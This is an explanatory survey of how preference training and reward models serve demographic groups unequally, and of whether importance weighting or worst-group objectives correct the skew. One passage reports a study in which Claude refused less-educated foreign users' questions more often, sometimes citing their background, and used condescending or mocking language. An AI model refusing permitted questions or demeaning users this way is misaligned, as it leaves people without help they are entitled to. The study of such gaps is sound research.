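Finished chat models serve several groups less well, including speakers of Indian and Nigerian English and, in some tests, users who say they had little schooling. It is harder to show that preference training causes these gaps, because they could also arise in the two earlier stages, pretraining on text and supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. The best way to find the source is to test the same model after each stage. One study that did this found that the largest gap arose mostly during supervised fine-tuning.

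### The same models before and after training

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested four chat models from 2023 and the earlier versions their developers released. To test dialect, they used transcripts of a game like Taboo, in which one player describes a secret word without using certain obvious clues. The players spoke American, Nigerian or Indian English. The model read each transcript up to just before the correct guess, then had to name the word.

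Two of the chat models, Zephyr and Starling, started from the same base model, Mistral 7B:

| | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, accuracy | about 8% | about 8% | about 8% |
| Gain from Zephyr's supervised fine-tuning, in points | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| Gain from Starling's supervised fine-tuning, in points | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on every dialect, but it opened gaps of about 14 and 16 points between American and Indian English. When all training was complete, the largest gap was 17.1 points. Preference training changed much less. It significantly raised Zephyr's accuracy on American English and did not significantly change Starling's accuracy on any dialect.

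The equal scores at the start may be misleading, because there is little room for a gap to appear when a model gets 92% of the words wrong in every dialect. The three sets of transcripts also come from different games, and some could be harder for reasons unrelated to dialect. The format of an answer can also affect the result. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 seemed to get worse with training because it was explaining its guesses and running over the limit of ten tokens (words or parts of words). With a higher limit, it improved, and it did best on American English.

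In other languages, training often helped. On a reading comprehension test in nine languages, none of the four chat models got significantly worse in any of them. On a second test, where models had to pick out the answer to a question from a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

The fine-tuning data probably explain much of this difference. Tülu's developers meant to use English examples, but about 13% were in other languages, whereas Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English. All four models got worse at picking out answers in Bengali. Tülu's data contained 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's contained none. But Ryan and colleagues compared existing models and didn't test whether retraining one with more Bengali would improve it.

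They also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. The table gives the model's agreement with Americans minus its agreement with people in another country, in percentage points:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Training moved the model towards American opinions relative to those of all three countries, but not relative to German or Australian opinions. The other chat models changed in similar ways. So did Yi, a Chinese model that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so the shift does not require an American developer or preference training.

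These results provide little evidence about the effect of having the wrong mix of human raters. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for Tülu, Zephyr and Starling. Llama 2 Chat did learn from people's choices, but Meta never released the version with only supervised fine-tuning, so nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of preference training.

### Education groups in a DPO-trained model

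Another approach is to train a model on people's choices and check how well it fits other choices by the same groups. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, trained Llama 3.2 1B with ordinary DPO on PRISM and on Community Alignment, then calculated a *preference margin* for each education group:

m_g = average over g's test pairs of [ log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) ]

A higher margin means the model is more likely to write the answers the group prefers. In both datasets, the education groups that supplied the fewest pairs tended to have below-average margins. An average over all pairs, Σ p_g · m_g, can hide this, as a pooled loss can.

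Low margins could result from DPO neglecting small groups, but they could also predate DPO. The margin after training is the reference model's margin plus the change from training. Suppose one group prefers longer answers. Long texts have low probabilities, so this group might start with a margin of −20 and another group with −10. If training adds 5 to each, they end at −15 and −5, although both benefited equally. Imai and colleagues don't report each group's margin before DPO.

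The test also used only 425 pairs from each dataset, so a group that supplied 3% of them would have about 13. And a group with few pairs is not necessarily underrepresented.

The paper's own method, MixDPO, lets the strength of preferences vary. It learns a distribution over β instead of fixing it, and averages the predicted probability of each choice over that distribution. It needs no information about groups. On PRISM, with a different model, Pythia 2.8B, its margins were at least as high as DPO's across education, age, gender and employment groups. But training could also raise everyone's margin just by moving the model further from its reference, so this is weak evidence that people would like the answers more.

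MixDPO's win rates are mixed. In the main results, one version raised Pythia's win rate on PRISM from 51.1% to 62.3%, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. A fuller table in the appendix gives 58.7% and 64.0% for what appears to be the same comparison. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, that version's win rate was 58.2%, compared with 69.3% for DPO.

### What audits of reward models measure

Several researchers have looked for bias in reward models, but they define groups differently. Some group answers by who rated them, others by the people they mention or the dialect they are written in. Only the first approach directly concerns whether a reward model matches its users' preferences.

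In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured this with the PRISM dataset. They turned each participant's ratings into pairs of answers, then checked how often each of nine reward models scored the participant's higher-rated answer above the other. For each trait and model, they calculated the gap in agreement rate between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. The table gives the median of the nine gaps and the number of reward models for which the groups differed significantly at the 5% level.

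| Trait | Median gap, in points | Reward models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 7.4 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 6.0 | 9 |
| Location | 5.8 | 8 |
| Age | 4.4 | 8 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2 |
| Employment | 3.6 | 8 |
| Marital status | 3.1 | 7 |
| Gender | 2.3 | 4 |

The gap between the best and worst groups tends to be larger for traits with many small groups, such as religion. If a reward model agreed with everyone 65% of the time, ten groups with 200 pairs each would still show a gap of about 10 points by chance. Significance tests help rule this out, but the ones here appear to treat every pair as independent. Someone who rates four answers to one prompt supplies six related pairs, so the real uncertainty is greater than the tests indicate. A group whose members rate less consistently would also agree less often with any reward model, even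 a fair one.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps for religion, ethnicity and location may reflect where data labellers live. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the gaps with records of who labelled each reward model's data.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with people's opinions instead of their ratings of chatbot answers. Each reward model scored every option c for a survey question q, and Elle converted the scores into shares, as if the model were a population of respondents:

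share of option c = exp( r(q, c) ) / Σ exp( r(q, c′) )

where the sum runs over all the options. Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups in surveys by Pew. How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model, but the seven models tended to put the groups in a similar order. They matched people from the American South with less formal education best.

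This result would be surprising if reward models simply inherited the views of highly educated annotators. It may instead arise because a reward model that barely distinguishes between the options gives each one a similar share, and so best matches the groups that are most evenly divided. With two options, for example, it would match a group split 50/50 almost perfectly and a group split 90/10 poorly. The ranking of groups would then depend on how much their members disagree with one another rather than on who labelled the training data.

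Elle also tested how reward models treat groups mentioned in the text. One dataset contains questions such as which of two people committed a crime, and some of the questions don't give enough information to tell. Some reward models favoured the stereotyped answer and others favoured "unknown", but all of them did worse on questions about disabled people than about some other groups. Such stereotypes can cause harm, but a disabled user asking about tax might still get good answers from the same model.

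In a second experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of various groups. A reward model scored answers written as a non-binary person −6.02 on average, those written as a man −5.57, and those written as a woman −5.47. No members of these groups wrote or checked the answers, so the lower scores may partly reflect how GPT-4o caricatured them.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defined groups by academic field. The study had eight reward models score 2,000 abstracts from each of eight fields, such as physics and economics, as responses to a request to write an abstract. Every reward model's average scores differed significantly between fields. The scores don't measure raters' preferences or the treatment of groups mentioned in the text. The gaps between fields also have little bearing on what a model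 learns, because preference training depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gave every answer about economics one point less, the best language model according to its scores would, in theory, be the same.

The paper also concludes that the best reward models are fairer, but its measure of fairness depends on where the reward scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. The measure is the difference between the highest and lowest field averages, divided by the overall average. Averages of 1 and 2 give a ratio of 67%, and adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9% without changing any preference. On a different statistic in the same paper, which avoids this problem, the reward model with the best benchmark rank had the second-largest differences between fields.

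Elle cites an audit by Mire and colleagues (2025) that found dialect bias in reward models. The audit covered 17 reward models, according to Li and colleagues.

A bias in a reward model may not reach the language model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues asked Starling's reward model hundreds of questions such as which country has the best flag. Its overall ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.85 with Americans' ratings in a 2023 poll. The language model trained with it ranked countries very differently, and its ranking still resembled that of its base model. The researchers suspect that such questions rarely came up in preference training. A bias on a common topic could be more likely to carry over.

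### Simulated raters

Simulations let researchers choose exactly who supplies the log. Berber and Oğuztüzün, in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, had a language model play 5,000 villagers whose mix of ages, education and incomes resembled that of the US population. For each of ten everyday problems, such as losing a job or arguing with friends, the model wrote one response the villager would agree with and one the villager would reject. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on these 50,000 pairs with DPO. Another copy of Llama 3 scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the answers from before and after training matched each villager's preferred response.

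The type of problem mattered most. The change in score was 0.075 lower for social problems than for financial ones. The paper describes this as a smaller benefit, but its regression implies a gain of about 0.03 for financial problems and a loss of about 0.045 for social ones. There were only five problems of each type, and one of the "social" problems was needing social assistance, so the wording of a few prompts could have produced the difference.

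Better-educated villagers also gained more, but only by 0.0008 for each step on a nine-level scale. The most educated therefore gained about 0.006 more than the least educated, less than a tenth of the difference between problem types. The education difference is statistically significant only because there were so many rows.

Since the villagers matched the population, the experiment doesn't test what happens when a group is underrepresented. At most, it suggests that training on a representative log can still benefit people unequally. Even this conclusion depends on whether a language model playing a villager without a high school diploma chooses as such a person would.

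### Users who describe themselves as less educated or less fluent

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models give less accurate information to some users. They put a short user biography before each multiple-choice question and compared accuracy with and without it. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate when the biography presented the user as less educated or as a non-native English speaker.

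In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote biographies that differed mainly in education and country. These are the results on school-level science questions:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
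| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points with the biography of the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama did worse with any biography than with none, and worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Its results therefore look more like general confusion than bias against less educated people.

Across the main experiments, Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. Some refusals cited the user's background as a reason not to answer a technical question. The researchers read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users.

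Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible for the gaps. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions, and training may discourage models from answering people they might mislead. But their study and HUMAINE both tested only finished models, so neither can show whether the gaps it found appeared during pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

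Pretraining alone could produce a similar effect. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly might follow a biography in broken English with a less informed answer. Claude sometimes answered in broken English, which is consistent with this. Testing the same biographies on a base model and on each later version would help settle the question. Using biographies by real people would also help, because a language model wrote many of the current ones, and the researchers acknowledge that these may exaggerate stereotypes.

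### Measuring inequality between raters

Most of these studies compare groups that the researchers chose in advance. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, compare individual raters instead, using measures that economists developed for income. In place of income, they use how well a model predicts each rater's choices. If a_u is the model's accuracy for rater u, ā is the average accuracy and n is the number of raters, the *Gini coefficient* is

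G = Σ |a_u − a_v| / (2n²ā)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of raters u and v. It is 0 if the model predicts everyone equally well and approaches 1 under extreme inequality. The *Kuznets ratio* divides the total accuracy of the best-served raters, such as the top 20%, by that of an equally large group at the bottom. The *Atkinson index* has a setting for how much weight to give the worst-off. At the most extreme setting, it is 1 − (lowest accuracy)/ā.

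These measures can give very different impressions of the same gap. Suppose a model predicts 70% of the choices of each rater in group A and 50% of those in group B, which is no better than guessing:

| | 95 raters in A, 5 in B | 50 raters in each |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.014 | 0.083 |
| Kuznets ratio (20%) | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| Atkinson index (most extreme) | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The Gini coefficient is close to zero when almost everyone gets the same accuracy, so it is a poor way to detect harm to a small group. The extreme Atkinson index detects such harm, but a single unlucky rater can determine the result. If a model is right 60% of the time and each rater has three test pairs, it will get all three wrong by chance for about one in 16 raters.

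How unequal the results look also depends on whether researchers measure accuracy or error. For two raters with accuracies of 80% and 90%, the Gini coefficient is 0.03. Their error rates are 20% and 10%, which give a coefficient of 0.17. In an experiment on predicting ratings of jokes, the Gini coefficient for errors rose during training as the average error fell. Part of that rise could come from dividing by a smaller average. But the largest error also rose, so the predictions got worse for at least one person.

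Gowaikar and colleagues also studied choices between AI-generated images. They compared CLIP, a general model for matching images with text, with PickScore, a CLIP-based model trained on people's choices. Among raters with more than 20 test pairs, average accuracy was 51% for CLIP and 65% for PickScore. PickScore had the lower Gini coefficient, 0.08 against 0.11, but the gap between the best- and worst-served raters was 92 points for both. PickScore started from a larger version of CLIP than the one it was compared with, so preference training may not explain all of its advantage.

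PickScore was only slightly more accurate for raters who had supplied training data (65.4%) than for those who had not (64.2%). The number of pairs a rater had supplied also had no clear relationship to how well the model predicted that rater's choices. This makes sense because PickScore gives an image the same score for every rater, and one person's pairs hardly affect that score. The number of other raters with similar tastes probably matters more. These results might not hold for chat preferences.

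An inequality measure can also improve because a model gets worse. A reward model that chose at random would agree with every group about half the time and appear perfectly fair. Li and colleagues propose training a reward model to give similar scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives. For one model, this reduced the average gap in agreement from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but accuracy on four standard tests fell by 5 to 11 points. The researchers report that agreement rose for groups the model had matched poorly, so the gap did not shrink only because the model got worse. Developers who use such measures should also report accuracy for each group.

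### From the log to the user

A skewed log harms a group if it changes what the model learns and that change makes the answers worse for the group. Researchers have observed parts of this process. Ali and colleagues used DPO to train models on different groups' ratings and found that the models behaved differently. There is weaker, correlational evidence that education groups with fewer pairs have lower preference margins, and that models do worse in languages missing from their fine-tuning data. Controlled experiments with a majority and a minority group can test more directly whether a group's small share of the log causes these gaps.

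Other steps remain inferences. Nobody has established that the make-up of the labelling workforce caused the gaps between groups in Li and colleagues' audit. It is also unclear how often such gaps reach the language model; Starling's opinions about countries, for example, did not. The last step, from a model's behaviour to its effect on users, has the least support. These studies used exam questions, old ratings or another language model to judge the results, and none had members of a poorly represented group compare answers from before and after preference training.

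## Can importance weighting correct the skew?

Importance weighting makes some logged pairs count more than others, so that each group's share of the training loss matches its share of the people a developer wants to serve. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes it as a direct way to address imbalances between groups. Weighting corrects the shares if the log records each user's group, but it adds no information about what a small group wants. Experiments on other kinds of neural network also show that its effect can fade during long training.

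### The group weight

In the pooled loss, each group's average loss L_g counts in proportion to its training share p_g. To make it count in proportion to the target share q_g instead, a developer multiplies the loss on each of the group's pairs by

w_g = q_g / p_g

The training shares then cancel:

Σ p_g · (q_g/p_g) · L_g = Σ q_g · L_g

The weighted loss therefore matches the target population in expectation. Any one log will still differ from that population by chance.

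In the log of 10,000 pairs, target shares of 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B give A's pairs a weight of 0.74 and B's a weight of 6. With these weights, training would no longer favour the update in the earlier example, which helped A slightly but hurt B.

Importance weighting can correct the skew only under three conditions. The developer must know each rater's group. Every group must have some preference pairs in the log, because no weight can make up for having none. Within each group, the members in the log must have similar preferences to the members who are missing from it.

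The last condition is the hardest to check. In the example of long and short answers, 40% of B and 54% of everyone prefer long answers. Suppose that 70% of the members of B who give feedback prefer long answers. The unweighted log then gives 60.5%, and weighting raises this to 63%, which is further from the correct 54%.

The weights also depend on the developer's target population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of people who use AI, weights its respondents to match AI users instead of all adults. Matching all adults would have shifted the sample towards the demographic profile of non-users. A developer who hopes to attract non-users might still choose all adults. On Pew's figures, the weight for Americans over 65 would roughly double, and the minority of older people who use chatbots would have to represent the majority who don't.

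### What weighting costs

Unequal weights make an average less precise, because a few heavily weighted pairs can move it a long way. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where both sums run over all the logged pairs. To reweight the 95/5 log to 50/50, a developer would give A's pairs a weight of about 0.53 and B's a weight of 10. The effective sample size is then

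(9,500 · 0.526 + 500 · 10)² / (9,500 · 0.526² + 500 · 10²) ≈ 1,900

so the weighted log is about as informative about the overall average as 1,900 equally weighted pairs.

Group B still has only 500 pairs. Giving each of them a weight of 10 changes neither B's average nor the uncertainty in that average. If 40% of B's pairs favour long answers, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with or without weights. The error is larger if the 500 pairs come from, say, 100 people, because one person's choices tend to be alike.

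In a large log, weighting is usually worth the increase in standard error. With target shares of 70/30, it removes a five-point error from the estimated preference for long answers and raises the standard error only from about 0.5 to 0.7 points. In a log of fewer than about 125 pairs, however, the unweighted estimate would be closer to the truth on average. A log of 10,000 pairs could easily have fewer than 125 about one subject, such as notice periods.

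A common compromise is *clipping*, which puts an upper limit on the weights. Capping B's weight at 3 instead of 6 gives the third row of this table:

| Weights for A and B | B's share of the weighted log | Effective sample size | Estimated preference for long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (unweighted) | 5% | 10,000 | 59% |
| 0.74 and 6 (target 70/30) | 30% | 4,300 | 54% |
| 0.74 and 3 (clipped) | 18% | 7,500 | 56% |
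| 0.53 and 10 (target 50/50) | 50% | 1,900 | 50% |

Clipping recovers much of the lost precision but leaves about half of the original error. Pollsters face the same trade-off. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, report that South Korea's election polling standards allow weights between 0.7 and 1.5 for sex, age group and region. Under this rule, a group that makes up 30% of the electorate would have to supply at least 20% of the respondents. Group B supplies only 5%, so a pollster would have to recruit more of its members before weighting their responses.

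### Groups defined by several traits

*Post-stratification* applies the same formula to cells that combine several traits, such as women in their thirties in Seoul. Each cell's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the data. Song and Hong tried this on a million synthetic profiles of Koreans, divided into 204 cells by sex, age group and province. The smallest cell had 246 profiles, and the weights stayed between 0.87 and 1.24.

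Preference logs are much smaller. PRISM has about 1,400 people with usable preferences, so 204 cells would average fewer than seven people each, and some would probably be empty. A developer could merge cells or use *raking*, which adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait at a time and repeats until every trait matches. Raking can correct the shares of older people and of Black people but still leave older Black people underrepresented. In the Korean data, raking cut the largest possible error in any combined group's share from 1.8 percentage points to 0.7, whereas post-stratification removed it.

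Neither method corrects for differences between sampled and unsampled people in the same cell. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age group barely reduced the systematic error. Preference logs could have the same problem, since demographic traits often explain little of the variation in people's ratings. For example, a log might match the census on every recorded trait and still contain too many people who enjoy testing chatbots.

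### Estimating weights without group labels

Most logs don't record raters' groups, but a developer may be able to estimate weights by comparing the logged prompts with a sample of the prompts that the target population sends. If one kind of prompt is six times as common in the sample as in the log, its pairs get a weight of 6.

Importance weighting corrects a prompt shift but not a rater shift. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) assume that the inputs may differ between the two populations but the relationship between input and label is the same. If members of A rated the answers to most of the prompts written in B's dialect, the weights would give more influence to A's opinions of those answers.

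Estimated weights can also be extremely large for prompts that hardly ever appear in the log. Liu, Fan and colleagues deal with this by first comparing the target population with a mixture of the target and the log. If θ is the ordinary weight and α is the target's share of the mixture, the new ratio is

φ = θ / (αθ + 1 − α)

which can't exceed 1/α. With an even mixture, a weight of 6 becomes 1.7 and a weight of 1,000 becomes just under 2. The method estimates this ratio, clips it and converts it back to an ordinary weight. The researchers prove that the estimates converge on the true weights as the samples grow. The rest of their analysis covers the prediction of numerical outcomes, not preference training.

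### Weighting doesn't settle disagreements

Suppose that 44% of A and 66% of B prefer the first of two answers. In the 95/5 log, it wins 45% of the comparisons. Weighting the groups equally raises this to 55%. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, preference training exaggerates both figures:

| | Preference for the first answer | Trained model's share of first answers |
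|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 45% | 12% |
| Weighted to 50/50 | 55% | 88% |

The model now follows the majority of the people it should serve, which may well be an improvement. But 45% of them prefer the second answer, and the model gives it only 12% of the time. Weighting has changed which group is underrepresented, but it hasn't brought the model's answers any closer to the proportions in which people prefer them.

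The result also depends heavily on B's 500 pairs. Even if the entire log compared these two answers, the weighted 55% would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Within two standard errors of 55%, the model's share of first answers would range from about 75% to 95%.

### Why the effect can fade

These calculations assume that the model reaches the best compromise between conflicting judgments. A large neural network may not have to compromise, because it can often fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights then gradually lose their effect.

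In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number. Networks trained with different class weights agreed with one another about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

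The logistic loss explains why. Once a network classifies an example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident. If m is the *margin*, the score in favour of the correct label, the loss for a large m is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

so a weight has the same effect as a fixed change in the margin. With weights of 10 and 0.53, B's examples count 19 times as much as A's, which is equivalent to a difference of log 19, or about 2.9. That matters a great deal when margins are around 3 and very little when they are around 300.

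Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect. This makes sense because small parameters keep the margins small. Dropout, another common way to reduce overfitting, didn't help, since it doesn't limit the parameters' size. Stopping training early also preserves the effect. But the strength of the correction then depends on the penalty or the stopping time as well as on q_g/p_g, and there is no obvious way to choose the penalty or stopping time so that the groups get their intended shares.

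Removing examples had a lasting effect where weighting did not, so a developer could discard 9,000 of A's pairs and train on 500 from each group. This would leave 1,000 pairs, whereas the weighted log has an effective sample size of 1,900.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, offer a theoretical explanation for these results. They prove that when a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly, training approaches the same boundary whatever the weights. The weights can still affect the model for a long time, because the approach can be slow. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving the bound can mean going from a thousand steps to a million.

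The theory has an exception. If no boundary can classify every example correctly, the weights permanently affect the compromise that a linear model reaches. This would happen with a preference log if raters gave opposite judgments of the same pair. MultiPref, a public dataset, can contain such contradictions because four people judge each comparison. In a log of clicks, each user usually rates answers in their own conversation, so a large model could fit every pair by learning peculiarities of the individual texts, even though A and B disagree.

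DPO's β doesn't prevent this. If a pair has only one recorded judgment, the loss keeps falling as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly, however large β is.

*Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) proposes multiplying each example's score, rather than its loss, by a group-specific factor. A smaller factor for the minority forces the network to reach a larger margin on minority examples, and this difference persists however long training lasts. On an image dataset where some classes had 100 times as many examples as others, the method raised accuracy on the worst class from 21.5% to 57.2% and also raised average accuracy. The equivalent in DPO would be a smaller β for B's pairs, but the paper tested only image classifiers.

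### Does this happen in DPO?

Nobody appears to have tested whether group weights lose their effect during DPO. Developers usually make only a few passes over the data, so the weights probably still matter when training stops. Byrd and Lipton's only language experiment supports this. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. This normally takes three or four passes, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 to stabilise.

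DPO training also tends to stop early. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) reports signs of overfitting in a DPO model's third pass over UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) finds that DPO ends far from its theoretical optimum, although margins grow steadily during training.

The closest direct test of rater weights is *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026). The researchers borrowed a procedure for choosing citizens' assemblies, in which a lottery selects a panel that meets demographic quotas. They weighted each PRISM participant by that person's chance of selection for a 145-person panel resembling US adults. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, making two passes over 57,750 pairs. GPT-5.2 judged the models' answers against principles that about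 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on.

The weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. Even this small advantage may not come from demographic weighting, because only the weighted version also kept people who had supplied many pairs from having extra influence.

Training only on the members of one selected panel worked much better, beating the unweighted model 61.8% of the time. Sana and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer representative panels to weights. But they also prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery might choose, so representativeness alone can't explain the gap. The chosen panel may have been unusually close to the principles used for judging. It also had only 5,737 pairs, which the model saw about 20 times each. A shorter run narrowed the gap slightly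 but didn't change the ranking.

Researchers could test whether the effect of importance weights fades during DPO training by trying several weighting strengths and comparing the models after one, three and 20 passes through the data. They would also need results for each group, which Sana and colleagues don't report.

### Weighting pairs or repeating them

A developer can apply a weight of 10 by multiplying a pair's loss by 10 or by showing the pair to the model ten times as often. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two are equivalent if every update uses the whole dataset. Real training uses small random batches, where multiplying the loss produces noisier updates than repeating the pair. About one in five batches of 32 pairs from the 95/5 log would contain no pairs from B, and in the others the few pairs from B would have a very strong effect on the update.

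Repetition avoids this but encourages overfitting. If half of every batch comes from B, a run that processes 10,000 pairs, the size of the full log, trains on each of B's 500 pairs about ten times. Li, Xu and colleagues observed this problem in machine translation, where a model overfitted its small set of Romanian examples before it had finished learning French.

They repeat the rare examples often at first and then return to the original proportions. This improved translation into languages with little data, with almost no loss in quality for the others. The method may suit preference training less well, because A and B may want different answers to the same question, whereas a model can learn Romanian without changing how it translates French. Ending with the original proportions would then make A's preferences dominate again.

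### Other kinds of weight

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) also uses "importance weight" for the strength of DPO's update on each pair, which is unrelated to population shares. A group weight multiplies this strength. In the earlier example, B's pairs supplied about a third of the total update strength. Reweighting to 50/50 would raise their share to 90% until the model ranked more of them correctly.

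Other methods weight answers instead of people. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) divides the chance that a new system would show an item by the chance that the old one did. For language models, the ratio uses the probabilities of whole answers. These ratios correct for which answers people saw, but not for who rated them.

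Group weights don't correct for which answers people saw, either, so a third answer can still decide the winner, as green did in the example of favourite colours. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example, in which raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% is enough to change the winner. Group weights also can't remove a bias that every group shares. Ferrara and colleagues simulated annotators who tended to favour answers signed with certain kinds of name, and DPO raised the favoured kind from half of the model's signatures to 96%. Changing the mix of annotators would do little to reduce this bias, because most of them share it.

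Some weighting methods could work against a small group. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose labels look wrong based on the model's own margins. This helps when many labels are wrong, but in a language-model experiment, at most half of the pairs it flagged had incorrect labels. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), on image generation, deliberately reduces the influence of pairs that seem to reflect a minority preference. If B's members sincerely disagree with A's, such a method may treat their choices as mistakes. One of B's pairs could then get a group weight of 10 and a reliability weight of 0.1, which would cancel out.

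## Do worst-group training objectives protect small groups?

A worst-group objective trains a model to reduce the loss of whichever group it currently fits worst. It adjusts the groups' weights during training, whereas importance weighting requires the developer to choose target shares in advance. This can help a small group, but only if that group has the highest loss and enough preference pairs to learn from.

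In place of the pooled loss Σ p_g · L_g, the developer minimises

max over groups g of L_g

This formula doesn't include group size. Suppose L_A is 0.5 and L_B is 0.6. Only B's loss counts, whether B supplies half of the log or 5% of it. The update in the earlier example, which lowered L_A by 0.01 and raised L_B by 0.15, would therefore increase the worst-group loss from 0.6 to 0.75. But if L_A were 0.8, the same update would count as an improvement, because A would still have the higher loss and that loss would fall to 0.79.

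### Group distributionally robust optimisation

This approach is generally called *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). It aims to train a model that does well on any mix of the groups. The worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training for every mix means minimising that group's loss.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested group DRO on image and text classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of water birds and land birds, usually in front of a matching background. A network can score well by recognising the background, but it then misclassifies water birds on land, which appear in only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

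With the usual training settings, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. The networks fitted nearly every training example, so no group had much loss left to reduce, but the networks still failed on new examples from the worst group. Group DRO worked far better when a strong L2 penalty or early stopping prevented a perfect fit. The table gives test accuracy for the worst group.

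| Dataset and settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour), usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (logical relation between sentences), usual settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, early stopping without group DRO hurt the worst group, probably because a short run fits mostly the common examples.

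Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and test. In Waterbirds with a strong L2 penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 1, this adds 0.045 to the loss of a group of 500 pairs and 0.010 to the loss of a group of 9,500. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

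Group DRO also did better than training on equal numbers of examples from each group. The advantage was small on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%) and large on MultiNLI (77.7% against 64.8%), where equal sampling seemed to overemphasise the rarest group at the expense of the others.

DPO usually stops after a few passes through the data, so it resembles the early-stopping experiments. It differs in a more important way, because each bird has one correct label and a better network can serve every group at once, while groups of raters may want different answers. Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B prefer the first of two answers, and that the model can't tell which group a user belongs to. If 95% of the logged comparisons come from A and 5% from B, the pooled loss trains the model to predict that the first answer wins 77% of the time. The worst-group objective trains it to predict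 50%, where the two groups' losses are equal. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the trained model chooses the first answer over 99.99% of the time under the pooled loss and 50% of the time under the worst-group objective.

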